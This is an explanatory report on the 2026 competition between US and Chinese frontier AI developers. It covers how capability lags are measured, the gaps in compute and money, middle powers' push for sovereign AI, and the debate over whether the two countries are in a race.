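# Frontier AI competition between states and the push for frontier models outside the United States, 2026

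## Frontier AI and the countries that make it

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached. Such a model can become ordinary within months. In December 2026, three American companies make the strongest publicly available models: Anthropic with Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI with GPT-6.2 Astra, and Google with the Gemini 4 family. Chinese developers are some months behind. No other country has a developer close to either group, so most of the world's governments, businesses and individuals use models from the United States or China.

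### The developers

Which of the three American companies leads depends on the test, but an American model came first in all three rankings described here. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) combines nine evaluations of office work, coding, science and general knowledge into a single score. Its November ranking, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), put Claude Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second. On Arena, a website whose users vote on answers without knowing which model wrote them, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon held first place that same week and Claude Fable 5.2 entered seventh, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *AI大模型周榜* (2026). *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) tested the models on tasks from fields such as chip design, law and cybersecurity, and GPT-6.2 Astra came first.

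A model is at the frontier only relative to other models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work, and none met the group's standard for an employee. Public rankings also leave out models that companies have not released. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, notes that developers may have reached today's scores earlier with private models.

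Few American companies make frontier models. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three that began as model makers (OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI) and a few technology giants that started in other businesses, chiefly Google but also Meta, Amazon and the chip designer Nvidia. Gul sees Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as the companies competing at the very top. That is broadly right, though Meta's Muse Wonder ranked fourth on Arena in November, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2.

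China has dozens of developers, with more varied origins. DeepSeek grew out of a side project at a hedge fund, and Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, came out of Tsinghua University. Alibaba (Qwen), ByteDance (Doubao), Tencent, Baidu and the food-delivery company Meituan all train their own models. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot AI have stronger models than Gul's description of them as minor players suggests, though it may be fair to their size. On 3 December, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the world's open-weight models, whose weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download. By Raschka's measure, it was about three months behind the American frontier.

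Elsewhere, the best-known companies are Mistral AI in Paris, Cohere in Canada with its German partner Aleph Alpha, Sakana AI in Tokyo and G42 in the United Arab Emirates, all named in Goldman (2026), *Cohere's European push highlights the rise of AI's middle powers*. South Korea's government supports several competing groups of companies. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) describes their models as strikingly well funded but not on a par with the best American and Chinese systems. Governments back many such projects as "sovereign AI". Strictly, the phrase means AI that a state can build, run or control and that no other state can withdraw. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) uses it more loosely, for strategies that let a country influence, develop and deploy AI in line with its national interests.

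Consumers and software developers favor different models. Among consumers, ChatGPT was far ahead worldwide in June 2026 and ByteDance's Doubao was first inside China, according to the Chinese business site 虎嗅网 in *中美大模型2026年差距判断* (2026). On OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes developers' requests on to many companies' models, eight of the ten most-used models in August had open weights, and Chinese companies had built seven of those eight, as Mozilla found in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). That figure covers only traffic through OpenRouter, so it leaves out customers that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, as a bank might.

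### What a frontier model needs

Frontier developers train and run their models on specialised chips, most of them designed by American firms such as Nvidia. The processing capacity these chips supply is called compute. Taiwan manufactures nearly all of the advanced chips, as Song, Tsukioka and colleagues (2026) note in *Sovereignty in the Age of AI*, a Tony Blair Institute paper. Production also depends on other countries. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that print the finest circuits, South Korean firms lead in the fast memory that sits beside each processor, and Japan supplies materials and wafers.

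A step in this chain that few firms or countries can perform is a chokepoint, because those who perform it can withhold it from others. Governments do so mainly through export controls, which are laws that require official permission to supply goods, software or technology to foreigners. American controls also cover some chipmaking equipment that other countries make with American technology, according to Brookings. Such controls can limit the computing power available to a developer. Yan Junjie, the founder of the Chinese developer MiniMax, gave the company's new M4 model 50 marks out of 100 in December 2026 and named limited computing power as the biggest constraint in building it, as Chi and Xu (2026) reported in *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* for the state-run Global Times.

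The chips then need data centres, which remove their heat and connect thousands of them closely enough to work on one calculation. About three-quarters of the world's AI compute is in the United States and 15 per cent is in China, according to Song and colleagues. A country that hosts a data centre does not always control it. The very large Stargate site in the United Arab Emirates, for example, depends on Nvidia and OpenAI.

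Some other countries have plenty of one input, electricity. Chatham House estimates that the power needed to train a frontier model doubles every year, and thinks it plausible that energy will be the main bottleneck by 2030, even for the United States. Gulf states can offer cheap fuel, and the cold air in Canada, Sweden and Finland cuts the cost of cooling data centers.

Few researchers have experience training models at this scale, and they move to where the pay and the compute are. An early British example is DeepMind, a London company that Google bought in 2014 for around $500 million. It is now the core of Google's AI research.

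Everything else on the list requires money, and the amounts now exceed most public budgets. Brookings reports that five American technology companies expect to spend more than $700 billion on capital investment in 2026, much of it on AI infrastructure.

Developers also need data. They begin with text, computer code and images, much of it from the public internet, and add material that they buy or commission, such as problems that specialists write and grade. Some train on the outputs of a stronger model, a practice called distillation. Companies with many customers also collect records of real work as people use their products. 虎嗅网 counts these records among the reasons for the American lead. Newcomers don't have them, though they can download much of the internet.

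### Training a model and running it

Training turns these inputs into a model. It starts with a network of numbers set at random. The computer gives the network a passage of text, has it predict the next word or fragment of a word, measures the error, and adjusts every number slightly to reduce that error. Frontier developers repeat this over trillions of fragments, on many thousands of linked chips, for weeks or months. In further rounds, the model attempts tasks, and the computer adjusts the numbers to make the approaches that worked more likely. The final numbers, called the model's weights, are stored in a file.

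Running the model, called inference, uses that file without changing it. For each question, the computer uses the weights to calculate an answer piece by piece. Answering a question takes only a small fraction of the chips used in training, and different data centres can serve different users without working together. The developer pays for a training run once, but the cost of inference recurs with every question and grows with the number of users.

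A country can therefore run a model that it could never have trained. Compute still matters after training, because current models give better answers when they calculate for longer, so a user short of chips gets worse answers from the same model. Artificial Analysis scored Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 35 points on its lowest effort setting and 58 on its highest, which cost about ten times as much per task.

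### Open weights, remote access and the off switch

A developer can keep a finished model's weights and give others remote access to it. The weights stay in a data centre run by the developer or a cloud partner, and users send questions and receive answers over the internet. The public can use Claude and the main GPT models only in this way, as Lambert (2026) explains in *Open Language Models*, a lecture at Harvard. Alternatively, the developer can publish the weights, which lets anyone with enough compute copy and run the model. Goldman writes that Mistral's customers sometimes run its models on machines with no internet connection. Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, but American companies publish weights too, and Amazon released its Ergo model in this form on 1 December.

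Whether a model is offered through remote access or as open weights determines who can switch it off. With remote access, every question passes through machines the developer controls, so the developer can cut off one customer, one country or everyone at any time. A government with legal power over the developer can order it to do so. Even long-standing customers, and hospitals or ministries that rely on the service, can lose access. With open weights, the developer can remove the download page and stop releasing new versions, but it cannot disable copies that others already hold, which keep working as long as their owners have chips and electricity.

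Hardware limits the control that open weights give users. Most users do not own enough of it to run the largest models, so they rent it from a hosting company. The host can cut them off just as a developer could, although they can then take the same file to another host. Models that fit on smaller machines are weaker. In Mozilla's comparison, the best model that fits on a single server was 10 points below the top score, and the best that fits on a single graphics processor was 23 points below it.

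Licences also impose legal limits. Moonshot requires a separate agreement from large companies that sell access to Kimi K3, and Google's terms for its first three generations of Gemma models reserved the right to restrict use remotely. Lambert notes that courts have yet to test many such terms. A published model also stays as it was at release, so a country that relies on downloading models needs someone, usually in China, to keep publishing new ones.

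An open-weight release also provides less than an open-source release, which includes the training data and code so that others can study or rebuild the model. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none supplied the training data information that the standard definition of open source requires. Having the weights lets others run and adapt such a model but does not enable them to build its successor.

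### The middle powers

Writers on AI call most of the countries with a stake in frontier AI "middle powers". The term usually means a state with real economic or diplomatic weight other than the United States or China, but it is used loosely. In 2018 CNAS's *Artificial intelligence beyond the superpowers* gave Australia, France, Singapore and South Korea as examples, and called such countries generally prosperous. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, whom Goldman quotes, uses the term for most advanced economies other than the United States and China. Goldman's own list includes Canada, Germany, Japan, Israel and the United Arab Emirates. Chatham House adds India and Indonesia, which are large but not rich. *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (Liu, 2026) applies the term most broadly, to "major, small and non-great powers".

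Some older literature defines middle powers by their attitude toward the great powers. The Belfer Center at Harvard describes them as emerging states that want to stand apart from the great powers, and names the Non-Aligned Movement of the Cold War as their forerunner. That description fits India well but fits Japan poorly, since Japan is a treaty ally of the United States. France and Britain are odd members under any definition, because both have nuclear weapons and permanent seats on the UN Security Council. All these countries depend on AI models or chips that another state could withhold. Their means of reducing that dependence differ enormously, so a claim about what "middle powers" can afford may be true of Japan but not of Indonesia.

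### A short chronology

- In July 2017 China's State Council published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which set the goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.
- In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began to require licences for exports to China of the most advanced AI chips and of the equipment for making them.
- In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek, then little known abroad, published the weights of R1, a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers, and American technology shares lost about $1 trillion in value, by Gul's account.
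- In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and the company, which could not check nationality in real time, suspended both models for all users for 19 days.

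## How large the gap between countries is, and how it is measured

The gap between countries looks much smaller when measured by model performance than by the resources behind the models. At release, the best Chinese models of 2026 performed about as well as American models that were four to eight months older. But the United States has about five times as much AI compute as China, and private investment in American AI in 2025 was 23 times China's reported figure. Europe, South Korea and the rest of the world are behind both countries, but evaluators have hardly measured by how much.

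### Turning test scores into months

A developer's capability lag is how long after another developer it reaches the same level of capability. The simplest way to measure it is to find the earliest frontier model that did as well as the developer's new model on the same tests, then calculate the time between their release dates. If no earlier model is a close match, an analyst can estimate the lag from the frontier's average rate of progress.

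The time horizon, a measure from METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, suits this second method. METR describes it in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The group pays skilled professionals to complete tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. AI models then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve that relates the time a task takes a person to a model's chance of completing it. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50 per cent. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. This figure measures the difficulty of the tasks by how long they take people, and the model usually finishes them several times faster.

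By November 2026 horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, and public models reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported. Suppose another country's best model has a horizon of 6.75 hours. Dividing 27 by 6.75 gives 4, which is two doublings, and two doublings at 3.6 months each make a lag of 7.2 months. As a formula:

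lag = doubling time × log₂(frontier horizon ÷ other model's horizon)

If a lag stays the same in months, the gap in hours grows. The two models in this example are about 20 hours apart today. If both countries stay on the trend, in 7.2 months the follower will reach today's frontier of 27 hours, but the frontier will have moved to 108 hours, widening the gap to 81 hours. The leader's models will then complete half of the tasks that take a person nearly three working weeks.

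The calculation depends on the accuracy of the horizons. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, a post by ErnestScribbler (2026) on the forum LessWrong, reran the analysis with more realistic uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that affects both models equally cancels out when one horizon is divided by the other. If an error of that size affected only one model, the 7.2-month estimate could be off by more than four months.

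Doublings in task length may also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined 26 models on 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Outside the range from 2 to 30 minutes, difficulty rose fairly steadily with each doubling. The formula is therefore more reliable for today's models than for those of a few years ago, provided the pattern continues on very long tasks.

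The model with a 6.75-hour time horizon is hypothetical, because few time horizons are available for recent models from outside the United States. In METR's log of measurements up to May 2026, the last Chinese entry is Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, from November 2025, and there are no European or Korean entries.

### How far behind China is

The most detailed comparisons of American and Chinese models come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department. CAISI uses item response theory, a technique from educational testing, and treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ. The probability that the model completes the task is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ is a function that converts any number into a probability. This probability is 50 per cent when ability equals difficulty,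 and higher when ability exceeds difficulty. CAISI then computes the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results.

CAISI (2026) applied this to DeepSeek V4 Pro in the spring, using 16 benchmarks and 35 models to build the scale. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 points and DeepSeek's model scored 800. Every 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten, so a 460-point lead gives GPT-5.5 about 14 times the odds. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro completes half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 per cent of the time. The nearest American equivalent to DeepSeek's model was GPT-5, which was then about eight months old, so CAISI put the lag at eight months.

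In June the Beijing company Z.ai released GLM-5.2. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), it was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time, and similar overall to GPT-5.2 from December 2025. That is a lag of six months. In cyber tasks, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software, it was similar to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February, a lag of four. The scores, in per cent, varied widely by subject:

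| Test | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (attacks on a browser component) | 21 | not tested | 41 | 57 |
| CTF-Archive (hacking puzzles) | 39 | 32 (estimate) | 71 | 66 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 42 | 44 | 78 | 80 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing reported software faults) | 75 | 74 | 81 | 90 |
| FrontierScience (olympiad science problems) | 75 | 74 | 79 | 83 |
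| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 91 | 90 | 96 | 93 |
| OTIS-AIME (school competition mathematics) | 99 | 97 | 100 | 100 |

These models all score over 90 on the mathematics and GPQA tests, so those tests can no longer separate them. Most of the measured gap is in cyber tasks and long programming tasks like those in PortBench. A ministry that wants a model to answer science questions would notice little difference between GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5, but a software company might notice a large one.

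Moonshot's Kimi K3 followed in July. It ranked third on Artificial Analysis's general index, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol (scaling01, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, 2026). But a joint British and American test of cyber tasks placed it significantly below the newest frontier models (UK AISI and CAISI, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Its overall score was 32.2 per cent, against an average of 76.2 per cent for the top American models (Shen, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026).

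Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October, did better than its predecessor. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes tests in which models had to break into three simulated computer networks. Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, which dates from June. The lag was therefore four months, or five counting to November, when Moonshot published the weights. Neither model completed the hardest network. In July, the institute had estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind in cyber tasks, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

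Epoch AI has the longest record of the gap. It combines results from many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. In a comparison of models released through December 2025, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months.

| Evaluator | Chinese model | American model it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
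| Epoch AI, general | all leading models since 2023 | various | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |
| CAISI, general | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 8 months |
| CAISI, general | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 6 months |
| CAISI, cyber | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
| UK AISI, cyber | Kimi K3.1 Pro, October 2026 | Claude Mythos 5, June 2026 | 4 months |

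The last four rows do not establish a steady catch-up, because they cover three companies and two kinds of test, and each lag is measured at the release of a Chinese model, when it is shortest. The lag then grows by a day every day until another Chinese model comes out.

The gap in months also depends on how index points are converted into time. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months and 8 index points. But Epoch AI also found that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, and at that rate 8 points would take about seven months. The most likely explanation is that the frontier rose faster than average in 2026, so a delay of a few months corresponded to more points than before.

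### Europe, South Korea and the rest

There is much less evidence about countries other than the United States and China. CAISI's comparisons and Epoch AI's figure for the national lag cover only American and Chinese models. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* compares the leading models of more countries on its nine-part index, but examines only the United States and China in depth.

One available measure is the number of notable models each country produces. According to Brookings, South Korea's science ministry used Epoch AI's list to count 59 for the United States in 2025, 35 for China and eight for South Korea. Four more Korean models joined the list in the first half of 2026. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index lists 50 for the United States and 30 for China, according to Caixin Global (2026). These totals are lower, but the ratio between the two countries is almost the same.

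Eight notable models in a year is a strong result for a country of South Korea's size, but it is weak evidence of the country's distance from the frontier, because a model can be notable without being among the world's best. Brookings places Korean models below the best American and Chinese ones but gives no lag in months. China's lag of about half a year is not a basis for estimating how far behind Mistral in France or the Korean groups are. They could be closer to the frontier in some fields, such as their own languages, and much further behind in long programming tasks.

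### Where the evaluators disagree

In April 2026, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* prompted headlines about near-parity. Caixin Global reported that the best American and Chinese models were only 2.7 per cent apart. Within three weeks, CAISI published an estimate that put the gap at eight months.

The two results are compatible because they concern different things. Stanford's comparison used Arena scores (Rogelberg, 2026), which come from users' votes. Many questions from the public are easy enough for several models to answer well. A percentage is also a poor way to express a gap in Arena scores, because the scale's zero is arbitrary. If the leading model has 1,500 points, a 2.7 per cent gap is about 40 points, which means voters prefer the leader in roughly 56 of every 100 contests. That margin is small, but it is not evidence of which models can do a day's programming without help.

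Other percentage estimates of the gap have fallen through the year. Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research firm, put it at 9 per cent in May and 6 per cent in June, after an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous twelve months, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put it at around 3 per cent. Some of the fall is real progress by Chinese developers, but some may occur because scores bunch together as all models approach full marks. GLM-5.2 is 4 points behind GPT-5.5 on GPQA and 36 points behind on PortBench, so the average gap between them would depend mostly on which tests were included.

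Sources also disagree about whether the gap is growing or shrinking. UK AISI thinks the cyber gap has broadly held since July. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. Raschka's estimate of about three months for Kimi K3.1 Pro is at the low end of the range. As of December 2026, a fair summary is that Chinese models are four to eight months behind at release. There is some sign that the gap has narrowed since 2025, at least in cyber tasks, but there are too few comparable results since the summer to establish a trend.

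### What distorts the capability figures

All these lags are measured between public releases. If an American company uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, and a Chinese rival releases its own immediately, the true lag is three months longer than the published one. Chinese developers may also hold models back. Outsiders can seldom check for such delays. The evaluators for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) had unusually deep access to the company, but Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

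Developers also tune their models to well-known benchmarks and choose which results to publish. V4 Pro looked about two months behind the frontier on the tests DeepSeek selected for its own report, but about eight months behind on CAISI's. CAISI's figure is more believable because the agency committed to its list of tests before seeing any results. In Moonshot's published results, Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on 12 of 35 benchmarks and higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, by scaling01's count. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

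PortBench is useful because CAISI keeps its tasks private, so no developer can train on them. American models also show a gap between public and private scores. Claude Opus 4.8 beat GPT-5.5 on the public SWE-Bench Verified, 87 per cent to 81, but lost to it on PortBench, 61 to 78. However, outsiders cannot inspect a private test for mistakes, and here they have to trust an agency of one of the two competing governments. CAISI does seem to have taken care to be fair. It ran the Chinese models at their developers' recommended settings and used a prompt from Z.ai that raised GLM-5.2's mathematics scores by 5 to 10 per cent.

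Distillation can widen the gap between a model's performance on familiar and unfamiliar tasks. A model trained on a stronger model's answers gets good at the kinds of questions the stronger one was asked, and it may be weaker elsewhere. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in November that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Poor results on private tests are consistent with that conclusion, but equally consistent with ordinary tuning to benchmarks, so the scores alone can't establish how much of the progress came from American models.

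The gap in what an ordinary user can get a model to do is smaller than the gap in the table. For the capability scores in its July assessment, CAISI tested the American models with some of their safeguards switched off, to see the most they could do. The public versions have those safeguards on, which block some cyber requests, while someone with a downloaded Chinese model faces fewer obstacles.

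### The gap in compute and money

The gap between countries is far larger in inputs than in models. The Tony Blair Institute estimates that the United States has three-quarters of the world's compute and China has 15 per cent, which leaves a tenth for all other countries combined.

China's share is the least certain of these numbers. Analysts can estimate the stock of American chips from the sales of a few large companies. They have less information about chips made by Huawei and other Chinese firms, and smuggled chips don't appear in official records. Chinese companies also rent computers in other countries, which a count by location includes in the host country's total. These omissions could be large without changing which country leads. If China had twice as much compute as estimated, the United States would still have two and a half times as much as China, assuming the estimate of the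 American stock is right.

Private investment in AI reached nearly $286 billion in the United States in 2025, compared with a reported $12.4 billion in China, according to Stanford index figures cited by Brookings. This 23-to-1 ratio exaggerates the gap because the Chinese figure excludes much of the country's state-directed funding. Both figures also exclude what companies spend from their own revenue, including Alibaba and ByteDance in China and Google and Microsoft in the United States.

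That corporate spending is recorded as capital investment, such as the $700 billion or more that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle expect to spend in 2026. Some of it pays for ordinary cloud services, and some of the data centres are outside the United States. Adding it to the $286 billion would count some of the money twice, because AI companies use much of what they raise to rent these data centres. The European Union's plan for up to seven large AI computing sites comes to about €30 billion in public and private money over several years, or about 5 per cent of what the five American firms may spend in one year.

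A country with a fifth of the compute and a small fraction of the investment has stayed within about half a year of the leader, partly by training more efficiently and partly by learning from American models. It is less certain that it can continue to do so. Data centres take a year or more to build, so most of the money American companies are spending in 2026 will go into models that nobody has tested yet.

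## How the ideas of a race and of sovereignty shape national strategy

The importance of a lag of a few months depends on what a country hopes to gain by being first. American officials mostly describe a race with China, while governments further behind talk more about sovereignty. Each word covers several aims, which call for different policies.

### What there is to win

People who describe AI as a race have at least four prizes in mind. One is military advantage through better intelligence, cyberattacks and weapons. Another is economic, since the country with the best AI may earn the most from selling and using it. A third is control of standards, because countries that build on one nation's chips and models may find it hard to switch. The last is artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks. Such a system could help design its own successor, so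 the first country to have it might reach superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, before its rivals caught up. Michael Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks Americans tend to define the race by this last prize.

How a government should use its best technology depends on what it is competing for. If AI will decide a war, the government should keep its strongest models and chips to itself, according to AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (2025). If it wants market share, it should sell them widely, and if it wants allies, it should sell them with conditions.

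Washington has moved between these policies. Under President Biden, officials cut China off from advanced chips, fearing that the first country to reach AGI would gain irreversible dominance, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Several of President Trump's advisers doubt that AGI is close. For David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, winning means that "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". By that definition, selling chips to China can be a way to win. The administration has since let Nvidia ship its H200 chips there under certain conditions. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) takes this as a sign that Washington does not consistently behave as if it were racing.

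The White House combined several of these aims in its *AI Action Plan* of July 2025. It opens the plan by stating that the United States "is in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence" and that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain economic and security benefits. In a preamble quoted by Computer Weekly, Trump called for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". In the body of the plan, which AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) reproduces, the White House wants the most powerful AI systems in the world but identifies slow adoption by large organisations as the bottleneck. It also wants leading American open-weight models, because these could become global standards. On the day of the plan's release, Trump issued three executive orders to promote exports of American AI technology, speed up permits for data centres,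 and address "woke AI" in government.

American officials also use the race to argue for speed and against regulation. *The AI Race Isn’t Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) reports that Vice President Vance has warned that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, considers moving too slowly riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI whose goals do not fully match those of the people in charge of it. Trump declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" in September 2026 while playing down calls for a slowdown.

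### Whether China is in the same race

The Chinese government's plans focus much less on AGI. The State Council's AI Plus initiative of August 2025 aims to spread AI through industry and public services, with a target of more than 70 per cent adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027. According to Transformer, the document does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan of March 2026 mentions AGI only in a cautious promise to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". China's main economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, whose benefits came more from wide use than from being first to develop them.

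Spending in China fits these documents. A state-led push for AGI would probably require gathering the country's compute into one project, and Beijing has not done so. Z.ai had raised about $2 billion from investors when Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Transformer quotes Kyle Chan of Brookings, who thinks Chinese developers compete on efficiency, adoption and robotics instead. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* contrasts this with an American obsession with AGI.

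But low spending is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders want, because they may lack the means to spend more. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, points out that putting all their resources into compute would make no sense for developers with fewer advanced chips and less money. If chips became plentiful, those developers might choose differently. The heads of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, agrees that China is ahead in spreading AI through society, but holds that it has "by no means de-emphasized" general AI. Published plans would also not reveal a secret state programme, although a large one would need chips that are already scarce, and Chinese companies would notice.

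The U.S. and Chinese governments compete over chips, models and export markets, but only U.S. senior officials have treated reaching AGI before the other country as a goal of national policy, and even they disagree about it. The most overt race for AGI is between American companies, as Ó hÉigeartaigh argues in *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*.

### How precautions turn into a race

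Two governments can end up in a race that neither wanted. Scholars of international relations call the mechanism the security dilemma. It works like this:

1. One state fears that a rival will use AI against it. As a precaution, it restricts the rival's supply of chips and builds more data centres of its own.
2. The rival cannot tell whether this is defence or preparation for attack, because the same chips and models serve both purposes. It assumes the worse, develops its own chips and looks for something to withhold in return.
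3. The first state takes this response as proof that its fear was justified, and tightens its restrictions.
4. The rival now has proof of its own. Each would be safer if both stopped, but neither wants to stop first.

Events since 2022 roughly fit this pattern. The United States restricted chip exports to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules later. In April and October 2025, China extended its export controls on rare earths, and the new rules covered foreign products containing even traces of Chinese material. In January 2026, it blocked Meta's $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up that had moved from China to Singapore. *Programmable Sovereignty* (García-Herrero and Dutta, 2026) treats both Chinese moves as ways of turning other countries' dependence into leverage, though the rare earth controls were a response to American tariffs as well as to AI competition. Rhodium Group's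 *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a snowball effect in which a cornered China might look for leverage in the Taiwan Strait.

Governments can count planes and missiles, but tests of AI capability are imprecise, so two states can disagree about which is ahead. Rendall and colleagues warn that both might go to war expecting to win. They think a preventive attack between nuclear powers is unlikely, because leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and might not be able to destroy a rival's programme. An attack would become more likely if one side could see the other's AI rapidly improving itself.

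Words alone can trigger the first step. The White House published the Action Plan while Samm Sacks, an American researcher on Chinese technology policy, was at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. A Chinese participant at a meeting there said the plan's opening line made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails.

The security dilemma explains a race only if both sides mainly want to be safe. If one side wants to dominate, its rival is right to fear it, and reassurance will not help. A Chinese planner who reads that the United States seeks "global dominance" can be alarmed without misunderstanding anything.

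### The critics, and what a lead is worth

Researchers were criticizing the idea of an AI race before ChatGPT was released. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh examined the risks of both talking about a race and running one, including conflict and cutting corners on safety. They accepted that talk of a race reflected real changes in strategy, such as China's announcement that it aimed to lead the world in AI. They also looked for other ways to describe AI development that would encourage cooperation.

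Ó hÉigeartaigh has since become more sceptical. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, a book chapter that Rendall and colleagues quote, he concludes that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a passage with the same argument, that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win. On this view, the story is dangerous because Chinese leaders may start racing too if they come to believe that Washington is racing for permanent dominance.

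Critics also point out that AI companies benefit from the race story. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. OpenAI's submission to the government on the AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times, including in support of looser copyright rules for training data. The Transformer article that collected these examples is not a second independent source, because it draws on a paper its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh. A company can also profit from a true claim. This history is a good reason to check what executives say about China, but the best evidence against the race story is still what the Chinese government publishes and funds.

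Even if China is not racing for AGI, a lead in capability can have military effects, most clearly in cyber operations. A country whose models find software flaws four months before its rival's can repair its own systems first, or attack first. Arbel and Tokson, who reject the race idea, grant that American superiority can be beneficial "on the margin", but they dispute that a lead lasts. OpenAI released o1, its first model to reason at length before answering, in September 2024 and kept its methods secret. But the release showed that the approach worked, and four months later DeepSeek published R1. Countries have held leads for decades in stealth aircraft and the most advanced lithography, but those depend on factories and manufacturing skills that are hard to copy. AI methods spread through papers, departing employees and the models' own answers.

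Self-improving AI is the best argument for a lasting lead, and AI coding agents already do much of the engineering behind new models. The length of tasks that models can handle currently doubles every 3.6 months, so a developer six months behind has models that can handle tasks about a third as long as the leader's can. If AI systems doing research halved the doubling time in both countries, a developer six months behind would have models that handle tasks only a tenth as long. Arbel and Tokson expect diminishing returns, with chips and electricity eventually limiting progress. They also expect followers to catch up once their own systems begin to improve themselves, but a follower that accelerates later can be very far behind in the meantime.

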